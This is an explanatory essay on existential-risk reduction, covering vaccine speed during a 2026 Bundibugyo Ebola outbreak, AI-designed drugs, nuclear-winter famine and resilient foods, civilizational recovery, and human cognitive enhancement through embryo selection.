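In some ways the response was the fastest ever. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland (2026) describe the role of their organization, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development. CEPI issued its first contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials of a vaccine designed at Oxford University. Volunteers received their first doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time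 it took in West Africa.

But the mission missed its target. The Oxford vaccine entered its efficacy trial on November 30, 199 days after the declaration. By then the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), but evidence that they worked was still missing. The trial enrolls people who have had contact with a confirmed patient, so health workers have to find those contacts. Lurie and Kelland describe contact tracing and case reporting as far too weak to support a vaccination campaign.

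### Cuts to public funding

Companies have little reason to develop a vaccine for a disease that may never spread, so governments pay for much of this research. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that funding for research on priority diseases other than Covid-19 fell 29% in the 2024 fiscal year. The US government provided at least 97% of the remaining funding for Marburg virus, MERS, Lassa fever and Hantaan virus.

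In May 2025, the US health department revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August, the department began winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists canceled contracts with universities and biotechnology companies, and rejected proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi. The Secretariat thinks the $500 million is probably the most the contracts could have paid, so the actual loss may be smaller.

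Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Scientists rejected the government's claims about safety and effectiveness as factually wrong, according to Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*. The large Covid-19 trials support the scientists on preventing illness, although protection against infection faded within months. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reported that Kennedy's department let some late-stage projects finish but ruled out new mRNA projects.

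CEPI has since filled part of the gap. In December 2025 it agreed to pay up to $54 million toward a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. It is also funding a Moderna mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo, which should soon join the trial in Congo. The US State Department backs CEPI's Bundibugyo program, even though another part of the US government has abandoned mRNA technology.

In September, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million from Britain, Norway and Ethiopia for its 2027–2031 plan, or $48 million a year. Britain is cutting its foreign aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3%, and France and Germany have also reduced funding for global health research. AI companies could offer CEPI thousands of promising designs, but CEPI would still need money to test them.

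### How far AI-designed medicines have gone

Researchers traditionally find antibodies by exposing an animal, usually a mouse, to the target, or by screening billions of synthetic candidates, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Robot arms create an antibody* explains. AI can now design antibodies from scratch. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs attached to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that attached. Earlier computer methods typically succeeded about 0.1% of the time.

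An antibody that attaches to its target may still fail because the body rejects it or breaks it down too quickly. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports that antibodies designed by another AI model had properties as good as those of approved drugs, and that some provoked little reaction in immune cells from ten donors. Those designs had not yet been tested in animals or people.

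Medicines that rely less heavily on AI have gone further. Generate Biomedicines' *First-in-Human Results for GB-0669* describes a randomized trial in healthy adults of an antibody against the Covid-19 virus that the company had improved using AI. The trial mainly measured safety and how long the antibody stayed in the body. In June 2026, Cambridge University and the company DIOSynVax announced that volunteers had tolerated a coronavirus vaccine containing an AI-designed protein. eWEEK's *AI-Designed Vaccine Antigen Clears First Human Safety Trial* (2026) points out that this small trial did not test whether the vaccine prevents disease.

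No AI-discovered drug had full US approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it beat a rival drug in a direct comparison. US regulators are expected to decide on it in March 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with conventional simulations of how molecules behave.

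The success rate in trials may matter more than the speed of design. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that these drugs tend to do better than others in the first phase of trials but may lose this advantage later. A 2024 analysis found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Only four of ten had passed phase 2, the first test of whether a drug works. That is about the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few to show whether the advantage really disappears.

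Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a drug's chance of success from the time its trial takes. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. If candidates succeed or fail independently, developers need to test 22 at that rate to have a 90% chance that at least one works, but would need only seven if AI raised the rate to 30%. No single trial would be shorter, but the first round would be much less likely to end in failure. In a pandemic this could save months, far more than the two days saved by faster design. However, Asimov Press argues that AI needs rich data from early human studies to get this good, and those studies are part of the slow process it is supposed to improve.

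### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners. They would do everything biologists do, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

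Amodei guesses that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, Amodei thinks that enough AI researchers working in parallel could make them at least ten times as often.

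Amodei does not expect a hundredfold increase. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Data can be scarce or noisy, and living things are so complex that even a brilliant scientist may be unable to predict what a drug will do. Laws and public attitudes also cause delays. He thinks AI could find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by building laboratory models that predict human reactions well enough to replace some trials.

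He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months and argues that two would have been enough. But two months after Moderna's first injection, the company had reported virus-blocking antibodies in only eight volunteers. Regulators could have acted on that evidence, but even with smarter design they would have had to decide how much risk to accept.

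Amodei's forecast is compatible with the 342-day calculation. He predicts how many discoveries AI can make in parallel over a decade, and he still allows about a year to develop one drug from start to finish. A pandemic response is a single series of steps, most of which have to happen in order, so AI might help most before an outbreak. For example, people could already have received a vaccine that protects against every coronavirus when a new one appeared.

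Amodei's prediction that medicine will prevent or cure nearly all infectious disease covers only natural disease, not engineered pandemics. He also observes that people generally get to use new medicines once they exist, which was true of Covid-19 vaccines in rich countries but much less so in poor ones.

### Shortening the trials

AI and other reforms could both shorten most of the steps:

| Step | What AI could add | Non-AI reform |
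|---|---|---|
| Identify the pathogen | Faster sorting of genetic sequences | Routine sequencing at airports and sewage plants |
| Design | More candidates with better odds of working | Prototype vaccines for each family of viruses |
| Laboratory tests and first doses | Predictions of which designs are easy to make | Contracts with laboratories and factories signed in advance |
| Human trials | Fewer failures and perhaps one-dose vaccines | Standing trial networks and agreed immune markers |
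| Approval | Faster drafting and checking of documents | Review of results as they arrive |
| Manufacture and delivery | Higher yields and better planning | Spare factories, advance purchases and more health workers |

Developers take a prototype vaccine through early trials against one member of a virus family so that they can adapt it if a related virus starts to spread. If regulators accepted the prototype's safety and dose results for the adapted version, developers could skip most of the 133 days of small trials. Roughly 25 virus families are known to infect people. If each prototype cost $100 million, covering them all would cost about $2.5 billion.

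The large trial could shrink if scientists knew which immune response predicts protection. Regulators already approve each year's flu vaccines without waiting for a new trial to test whether they prevent illness. Taking both sets of human trials out of Moderna's timeline would leave 97 days, just inside the target, without any improvement in design. But the Secretariat reports that few of these immune markers are widely accepted and that no new ones appeared in the past year. Rare side effects would also be harder to catch before millions of people had received the vaccine. AI might help find the markers, but researchers would still have to check them against real infections.

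When a large trial is unavoidable, having a hospital network ready to run it can save weeks. Britain's RECOVERY trial used the health service's existing research network and enrolled its first Covid-19 patient on March 19, 2020. By June 16, 89 days later, it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap existing steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Such networks are scarce where many outbreaks begin. The Secretariat counted roughly 1,000 trials for priority diseases in Africa from 2020 to 2025, about 40% of them in South Africa.

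Spare factories are expensive because they have to pay staff and maintain equipment between emergencies, though staff can stay in practice by making routine vaccines. Buyers are just as important. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has a "push-pull" plan with CEPI for Bundibugyo that combines development funding with support for demand, according to Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (2026). AI could make each dose cheaper to produce, but the poorest countries would still need someone to pay for it.

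## Food, shelter and recovery after a global catastrophe

If masks, vaccines and treaties all fail to stop a catastrophe, civilization's recovery depends on whether enough people survive and enough farms and factories keep working.

Ord's estimates of existential risk already depend heavily on humanity's ability to recover. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge et al., 2024) cites a chance of nuclear war of about 1% a year, which implies a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war in a century. Yet Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at only 0.1%. Together, these figures imply that civilization would come through a century with a nuclear war more than 99% of the time. Some of those wars would be small, but coming through the others would depend on people surviving the aftermath and rebuilding.

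### How harvests could fail

Burning cities produce soot. If the fires are intense enough, hot air carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within weeks. It then spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years.

A very large volcanic eruption would have a similar effect, mainly through sulfur. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, cooled the planet enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the next summer. Rivers and colleagues put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about 0.01% a year. Volcanic particles would fall out of the atmosphere sooner than soot, whose cooling effect could last 10 to 15 years.

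The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from modeling published in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022:

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tons | 7% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tons | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tons | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

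The last column assumes that international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that the world population is about 6.7 billion, as in 2010. In the largest war, croplands would be almost 15°C colder at the worst point.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists broadly agree that this much soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet severely, but not on how much would get there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that opinion divides largely by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies expect severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, are more doubtful.

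Published estimates of the climate effects of nuclear war range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed." In 2018 a Los Alamos team simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to change the climate much. Critics replied that the simulated district, based on a suburb of Atlanta, had far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. Jehn (2026) writes in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* that outsiders cannot easily check the Los Alamos result because the data and code are hard to obtain. Jehn also criticizes the other side of the debate, because many of its studies use the same climate simulations from a small group of researchers.

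Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger of nuclear winter, since a first strike makes less sense if it would also ruin the attacker's harvests. That is a good reason to check the laboratories' findings independently, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Ross accepts that the scientists who first warned of nuclear winter were not politically neutral either.

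At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee did no modeling of its own and did not choose between the two sides. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the explosions to the fires, the smoke, the climate and the harvest. It also thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The largest of its four scenarios has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the *Nature Food* modeling.

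If soot decreased in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads would put about 68 million tons into the stratosphere, still more than the amount that halves the harvest. The figure could be much lower if most warheads hit missile silos and remote bases, or higher if they hit the most crowded cities. The committee wants several teams to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations panel expects to publish an assessment in 2027.

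### Feeding people without normal harvests

The world's food stores would last about six months, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025). Feeding eight billion people through a five-year winter, at 0.6 kilograms of grain each a day, would take almost nine billion tons, or about three years of the world's grain harvest. At $250 a ton, the grain would cost $2.2 trillion, not including storage.

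The engineer David Denkenberger and the organization he co-founded, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), have therefore looked for foods that people could start producing quickly after the sky darkened. They call these resilient foods.

The fastest remedy is to stop giving crops to animals and fuel plants. Livestock eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% go to biofuels and other uses. If people ate these crops instead, the food available in a normal year would rise by about 70%. In the worst winter, Argentina could not feed its population if it kept producing meat and biofuel at current levels, but it could feed nearly four times its population if it stopped producing both.

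Rivers and colleagues modeled how much of the world's population such measures could feed if 150 million tons of soot were in the stratosphere. The percentages are the share of people who could get 2,100 calories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing.

| Measures, each added to the ones above | No international food trade | Trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and a gradual shift of feed and fuel crops to people | 29% | 52% |
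| Rationing, with people fed before animals and fuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

With no measures and no trade, the figure is 15%. Five resilient foods account for the gains in the last row:

| Food | What the modeling suggests | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-tolerant crops moved to the tropics | After 10 months, the worst harvest is 17% of normal instead of 11% | Seeds, and farmers who have never grown these crops |
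| Seaweed | About 10% of people's calories, for $0.50 a dry kilogram or less | Rope production would have to grow 300-fold |
| Simple plastic greenhouses | About 30% of the world's food after the first year | Plastic sheeting, and the cost of the food |
| Sugar from wood and crop waste | A day's calories for $0.43 to $0.91 | Converting two-thirds of the world's paper mills |
| Protein from bacteria that eat natural gas | A day's protein for $0.15 to $0.25 | Expensive factories that take years to build |

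Modeling suggests that seaweed farms could produce far more than 10% of the calories people need, but seaweed contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it poorly. Animals could eat some of the seaweed that people don't.

All five foods exist today. Factories made gas-based protein on an industrial scale in the 1970s, according to the review *Microbes*, and companies now sell it for fish and livestock feed. One kind of seaweed farming in the South China Sea grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares in 2011. Nobody has shown that any of these industries could grow as fast as the model requires. For example, Rivers and colleagues assume 190 million hectares of greenhouses, nearly 150 times the area that existed in 2019. The crop models are also uncertain, because nobody has calibrated them for such dim light. ALLFED and Pennsylvania State University are now growing plants under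 those conditions to test how they respond.

Another difficulty is that six months of stores would run out before relocated crops made a difference, so the plan depends on strict rationing from the start. In the model without trade, late-arriving foods do little for Nigeria, because its stores are small and it would face a shortage within the first six months.

Rivers and colleagues describe their results as a best case, which leaves out damaged roads and power grids, continuing war and financial collapse. ALLFED funded the study, and its researchers produce much of the work on resilient foods. Their estimate that $30 million to $300 million of research and pilot plants would prepare the world for a reasonably successful start therefore needs testing by others. Still, the top of that range is less than NASA spent on its asteroid deflection test.

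A more skeptical analysis, the *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, compared preparation of this kind with donations to the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. It estimated a 53% chance that preparation would do less good per dollar and an 18% chance that it would do at least ten times as much. Much of the uncertainty was about how likely nuclear winter is and whether governments would use the results of a pilot study in a crisis.

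Trade may be the weakest part of the plan. In the model, about a third of the world's people starve without it, even if every resilient food succeeds. Governments restricted food exports in 2007–2008, 2020 and 2022, even though harvests were close to normal. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that the food trade copes well with small shocks but poorly with large ones. Exporters might keep selling food if countries had agreed in advance to share seeds, fuel and fertilizer in return. Jehn thinks the main obstacles are distribution, trade and coordination, not physics or technology, but researchers have hardly studied how to keep trade going after a nuclear war.

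### When the power fails

A catastrophe could also destroy industry without blocking sunlight. Solar storms, cyberattacks or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could knock out power grids, and a severe pandemic could keep the people who run them at home. García Martínez and colleagues report that without fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, yields would fall by 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for corn. A large nuclear war could reduce sunlight and knock out power at the same time. According to Jehn, deeper frost would probably also disrupt drinking water in much of the Northern Hemisphere.

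Recovery would be faster if countries kept spare parts for the equipment that is hardest to replace. A large transformer, for example, can take years to arrive even when factories are working normally. García Martínez and colleagues also suggest that governments draw up a "reverse roadmap," a plan for falling back temporarily on simpler ways of farming and supplying water and energy. People have made such shifts before. During the Second World War, hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on gas made from wood, and Cuban farmers turned to oxen in the 1990s after the Soviet Union stopped supplying cheap fuel.

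Before a catastrophe, AI could draft emergency plans for countries that have none, or rewrite planting instructions for each region and language. But Rivers and colleagues relied on linear optimization, a standard mathematical method that predates modern AI, to find the best use of food stores. The missing information about how crops grow in dim light has to come from experiments on real plants.

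AI would be much less dependable after a global catastrophe. Data centers need steady electricity, cooling and working networks. Nearly all of the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan. A small model on a laptop might still explain how to grow potatoes or repair a pump, but a printed manual could do the same without electricity. AI is therefore a complement to preparation, and a recovery plan that depends on it working after the disaster is a poor one.

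### Islands, stores and shelters

Some places would do much better than others. In 2023 the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for island countries that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on other aspects of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland also topped their earlier ranking of islands as pandemic refuges.

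Even a country that could grow enough food might be attacked or run short of fuel. Australia hosts American military facilities that an enemy might attack. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and its farms and trucks need imported diesel. García Martínez and colleagues report that New Zealand's current frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone there after a nuclear war, but that planting more of them could. They suggest making some of the fuel for farm machinery from canola.

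Finland has prepared more thoroughly than most countries. Its National Emergency Supply Agency aims to keep at least six months' supply of grain for human consumption, along with fuel and other essentials, funded partly by a levy on energy. Finland also has civil defense shelters for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Owners of large buildings must provide shelters, many of which serve as parking garages or sports halls in normal times. Switzerland has roughly enough shelter places for its whole population.

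These shelters would protect people from explosions and fallout for days or weeks, but not from years of hunger. Finland is so far north that it could grow almost nothing in the worst winter, so its stored grain would only give it time to import food or start making sugar from its forests. But it has maintained its system for decades, whereas California abandoned its mobile hospitals and masks within a few years. Finland's long border with Russia probably explains much of the difference. Sweden ran down most of its stores after the Cold War and began rebuilding them only when it felt threatened again.

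Some researchers have proposed building permanent, staffed refuges underground or on remote islands to ensure that somebody survives. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that such refuges would help in only a few scenarios, because submarines, government bunkers and isolated communities already offer similar protection. Refuges would be most useful against a pathogen that spread everywhere before anyone noticed, and only if people had entered them in time.

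### Would a collapsed civilization recover?

If a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive 3,000 years ago. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that even a loss of 99.99% would probably not lead to extinction. Survivors would live in many scattered groups, so one group's failure would not doom the rest. They would also have stored food, tools and buildings to use while they learned to farm.

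Rebuilding an industrial civilization is harder to predict. MacAskill is fairly optimistic because survivors would inherit books, domesticated crops and large amounts of refined metal, none of which their ancestors started with. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years without destroying its states or its technology.

There is less historical evidence that survivors could rebuild industry than that they could rebuild farming. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution began only once, in a country with plenty of coal near the surface. Miners have since taken much of the most accessible coal and oil. Enough accessible coal probably remains for a second attempt, and Brazilian steelmakers already use charcoal in some of their furnaces. Still, MacAskill considers the loss of easy fuel one of the main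 threats to recovery and a reason to leave coal in the ground. Also, no past collapse was global, so survivors could usually learn from or trade with neighbors who had escaped.

A civilization that recovered would face the dangers of nuclear weapons and biotechnology again, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a world set back to 1924. It might also be harsher or less free. Even so, raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 95% would halve the existential risk from a global collapse, though preventing the collapse would also save the people it would have killed.

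## Human cognitive enhancement

Raising human ability is another way to lower existential risk, alongside treaties, vaccines and food stores, which rely on the abilities people already have. One way to raise it is genetic enhancement, which Scott Alexander thought was the only technology besides AI that might prevent civilization's decline.

Some dangers persist because nobody knows how to solve the problems behind them, such as how to align a superintelligent system or inspect a biological laboratory without exposing its trade secrets. The people who solve such problems tend to be unusually able, and a small rise in average ability would produce many more of them. IQ tests have an average score of 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Roughly 1 person in 740 scores above 145. If everyone scored three points higher and the spread stayed the same, about 1 in 390 would.

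Enhancement might also help people judge risks, since superforecasters do better than most people on reasoning tests. But brief training also made ordinary forecasters more accurate, without the wait for a new generation to grow up. The case for enhancement is therefore stronger for problems that even well-trained people can't solve.

### Schooling, iodine and lead

In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about one to five points, depending on how researchers estimated the effect. The estimate was about one point in studies that compared people with the same earlier test score but different amounts of later education, about two in studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer, and about five in studies that compared children born just before and just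 after the cutoff date for starting school.

The two-point figure is probably the best guide for governments because it comes from actual reforms. Psychologists disagree about whether school improves reasoning in general or only the skills the tests measure.

Iodine deficiency during pregnancy harms the baby's brain. Children in severely deficient regions score roughly 7 to 13 IQ points lower than similar children who get enough iodine. American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924, and the economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Iodizing salt costs a few cents per person a year. But almost nine in ten households worldwide now use iodized salt, so most of the gain has already happened.

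More remains to be done about lead. UNICEF and the nonprofit Pure Earth estimated in 2020 that about 800 million children, one in three, had at least 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. In a 2005 analysis of seven studies, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *New cause area* estimates that preventing this damage costs less than $1 per IQ point, but gives no source. Removing lead would be cheap even at several times that cost.

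These measures prevent poverty and pollution from reducing cognitive ability. They can't raise it indefinitely, because a child with no lead in the blood gains nothing from further lead cleanup.

### Stimulants and brain implants

Drugs can improve cognition within hours, but only slightly. Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials in healthy adults in 2020 and found that methylphenidate, a treatment for attention disorders, improved performance by about 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to three IQ points. Modafinil, which treats narcolepsy, improved it by about 0.1, and amphetamine had no clear effect. The gains were limited to particular laboratory tasks and lasted only while the drug was active. In a 2023 experiment, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave such drugs to 40 people solving hard puzzles. The drugs made them try harder but choose worse moves.

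Brain implants can let paralyzed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text, but none has made a healthy person more intelligent. The closest to enhancement is a 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They recorded patterns of brain activity from successful memories and later stimulated the brain with similar patterns, which improved the patients' memory by about 35%. Epilepsy often damages memory, so healthy people might gain less.

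*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post, argues that humanity's only good future is one where people use implants to keep up with AI. It estimates that this would take about 15 years and that people would lose control of AI in about six. One commenter replied that human thinking is limited by its own speed, so a faster connection to a computer would not help much. Another had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancement but left after deciding that large gains were 50 to 75 years away.

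Adult brains are also hard to improve because genes have much of their effect on intelligence during early development. It might take a year to learn whether a new implant or drug had worked in one person. Genetic methods have an advantage because researchers can learn from the genes and test scores of people who are already alive.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells taken from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait based on the combined effects of many small genetic differences. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

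The programs that produce the scores used in embryo selection apply machine learning to data from hundreds of thousands of people to estimate the effects of up to a million genetic differences. These programs are narrow tools rather than advanced AI, so embryo selection counts as a non-AI route here. Better AI might make the predictions more accurate, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

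A score can look more accurate than it is. Genes that are common in wealthy families may predict high test scores because of the wealth. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers therefore need to test a score on siblings, who grew up in the same home. If *r* is the strength of the prediction in such a test, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one, the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

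*gain = 15 × (r / √2) × i*

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides by √2 because a couple's embryos differ from one another less than strangers do. The last term, *i*, is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is above the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

| Number of embryos | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.45 | *r* = 0.71 |
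|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.3 points | 12.0 points | 18.8 points |

Doubling the accuracy of the score doubles the gain, but going from ten embryos to 100 adds only about 60%.

The last column matches the figures that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published in 2014. They estimated what selection might eventually achieve, and their assumptions amount to a score that explains half of all differences in IQ. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues found that selection using the scores available at the time would produce an average gain of about 2.5 points. They also found that in most of the large families they studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest. The two papers use much the same mathematics and differ mainly in the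 accuracy of the score.

Analysts disagree about how accurate the scores can get. In *Embryo selection*, the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that selecting among ten embryos could gain at most nine IQ points, with about three achievable in 2016. The geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the maximum at about six in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*.

The American company Herasight, which began selling embryo predictions publicly in 2025, reports an *r* of about 0.45. By the formula, that means a gain of 7.3 points with ten embryos, above Gusev's ceiling. Herasight's researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in a British database and 736 in an American one. The British result was 0.355 before they corrected for measurement error in the test, which took only a few minutes. Without the correction, the gain from ten embryos would be 5.8 points. The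 correction makes sense because parents care about a child's ability rather than the result of one short test, but it depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test was.

Herasight would not reveal exactly how it built the score, so outsiders can't reproduce the main result. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. A score built from public data supported the other findings, including that the prediction still works fairly well when comparing siblings.

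Nobody has yet shown that children chosen as embryos through polygenic screening grow up to match the predictions. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the screening as experimental and notes that most of the evidence comes from modeling. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, professional societies have warned that it isn't ready for fertility clinics, and clinics do not offer it as standard care.

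Actual gains would be smaller than those in the table, because the best embryo often fails to produce a baby. If each embryo had a 50% chance of producing one, the average gain from choosing among five embryos at Herasight's accuracy would fall from 5.6 points to about 3.

The effect on society would be smaller still. About 95,000 babies are born through IVF in the United States each year. Even if they all gained the full 5.6 IQ points, and would otherwise have averaged 100, only about 280 more of them would score above 145. Almost 5,000 of the babies born in the country each year would already score that high. Protecting 100 million children from a three-point loss would add about 120,000 people above 145, if those children would also otherwise have averaged 100.

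### Lab-grown eggs and gene editing

Much larger gains would require many rounds of selection. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. Each round might take months instead of decades, and no child would be born until after the last round. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds could raise IQ by up to 65 points, and that ten rounds could raise it by up to 130.

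Researchers have grown eggs from mouse stem cells and used them to produce healthy pups, but they have not managed this with human cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon made 82 eggs by putting DNA from human skin cells into donor eggs. After fertilization, only about 9% reached the age at which clinics usually transfer embryos, and those had abnormal chromosomes.

The predictions would also become less reliable with each round. Geneticists build the genetic scores from data on people with ordinary combinations of genes, and hardly anyone has an IQ above 160. Predicting an IQ of 200 requires assuming that thousands of small effects keep adding up far beyond the range of people tested. Some combinations might have no effect or cause disease.

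Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not match the natural variant he was trying to copy. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Raising intelligence would be much harder, because each known variant has a tiny effect and researchers often can't tell which of several neighboring variants is responsible. A scientist would have to make hundreds of edits without damaging anything else. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away."

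| Method | What exists | Legal position | Earliest large effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Drugs with small, temporary effects | Most countries require a prescription | None expected |
| Brain implants | Trials in people with disabilities | Regulators allow them in approved trials | Unknown |
| Selecting embryos for IQ | A few American companies sell it | No US federal law forbids it. British clinics may not do it | Late 2040s |
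| Repeated selection | Lab-grown eggs in mice only | Britain bans lab-grown eggs in fertility treatment | 2060s |
| Editing embryos for IQ | Nothing usable | Most countries with a policy ban it | 2050s |

The estimates in the last column are rough and include about 20 years for a child to grow up. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries banned the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it. Bans on embryo selection are harder to enforce. Some British patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data from a clinic and sent it to an American company for ranking.

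Demand for healthier children may advance embryo screening whether or not parents want to select for intelligence. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing the embryo at lowest risk of a disease can help much more than only excluding those at highest risk, which helps little. A company that ranks embryos by diabetes risk could use the same DNA to rank them by predicted IQ.

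### Benson-Tilsen's case

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project has made the most detailed case for enhancement as a defense against existential risk from AI. He envisions gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person very gifted. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) begins with the reversal test, an argument Bostrom and Ord introduced in 2006. If making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it.

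The test is less decisive than it looks. People with less ability might never have built nuclear weapons or AI. Now that they exist, lower ability would probably make accidents and misjudgments more common. But this applies only to existing technologies, and higher ability would also lead to new ones sooner.

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient open with a knife, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI system that causes havoc than one that reliably helps people. If the first failure kills everyone, researchers can't learn by trial and error. They have to understand the problem in advance, which is where greater intelligence should help most.

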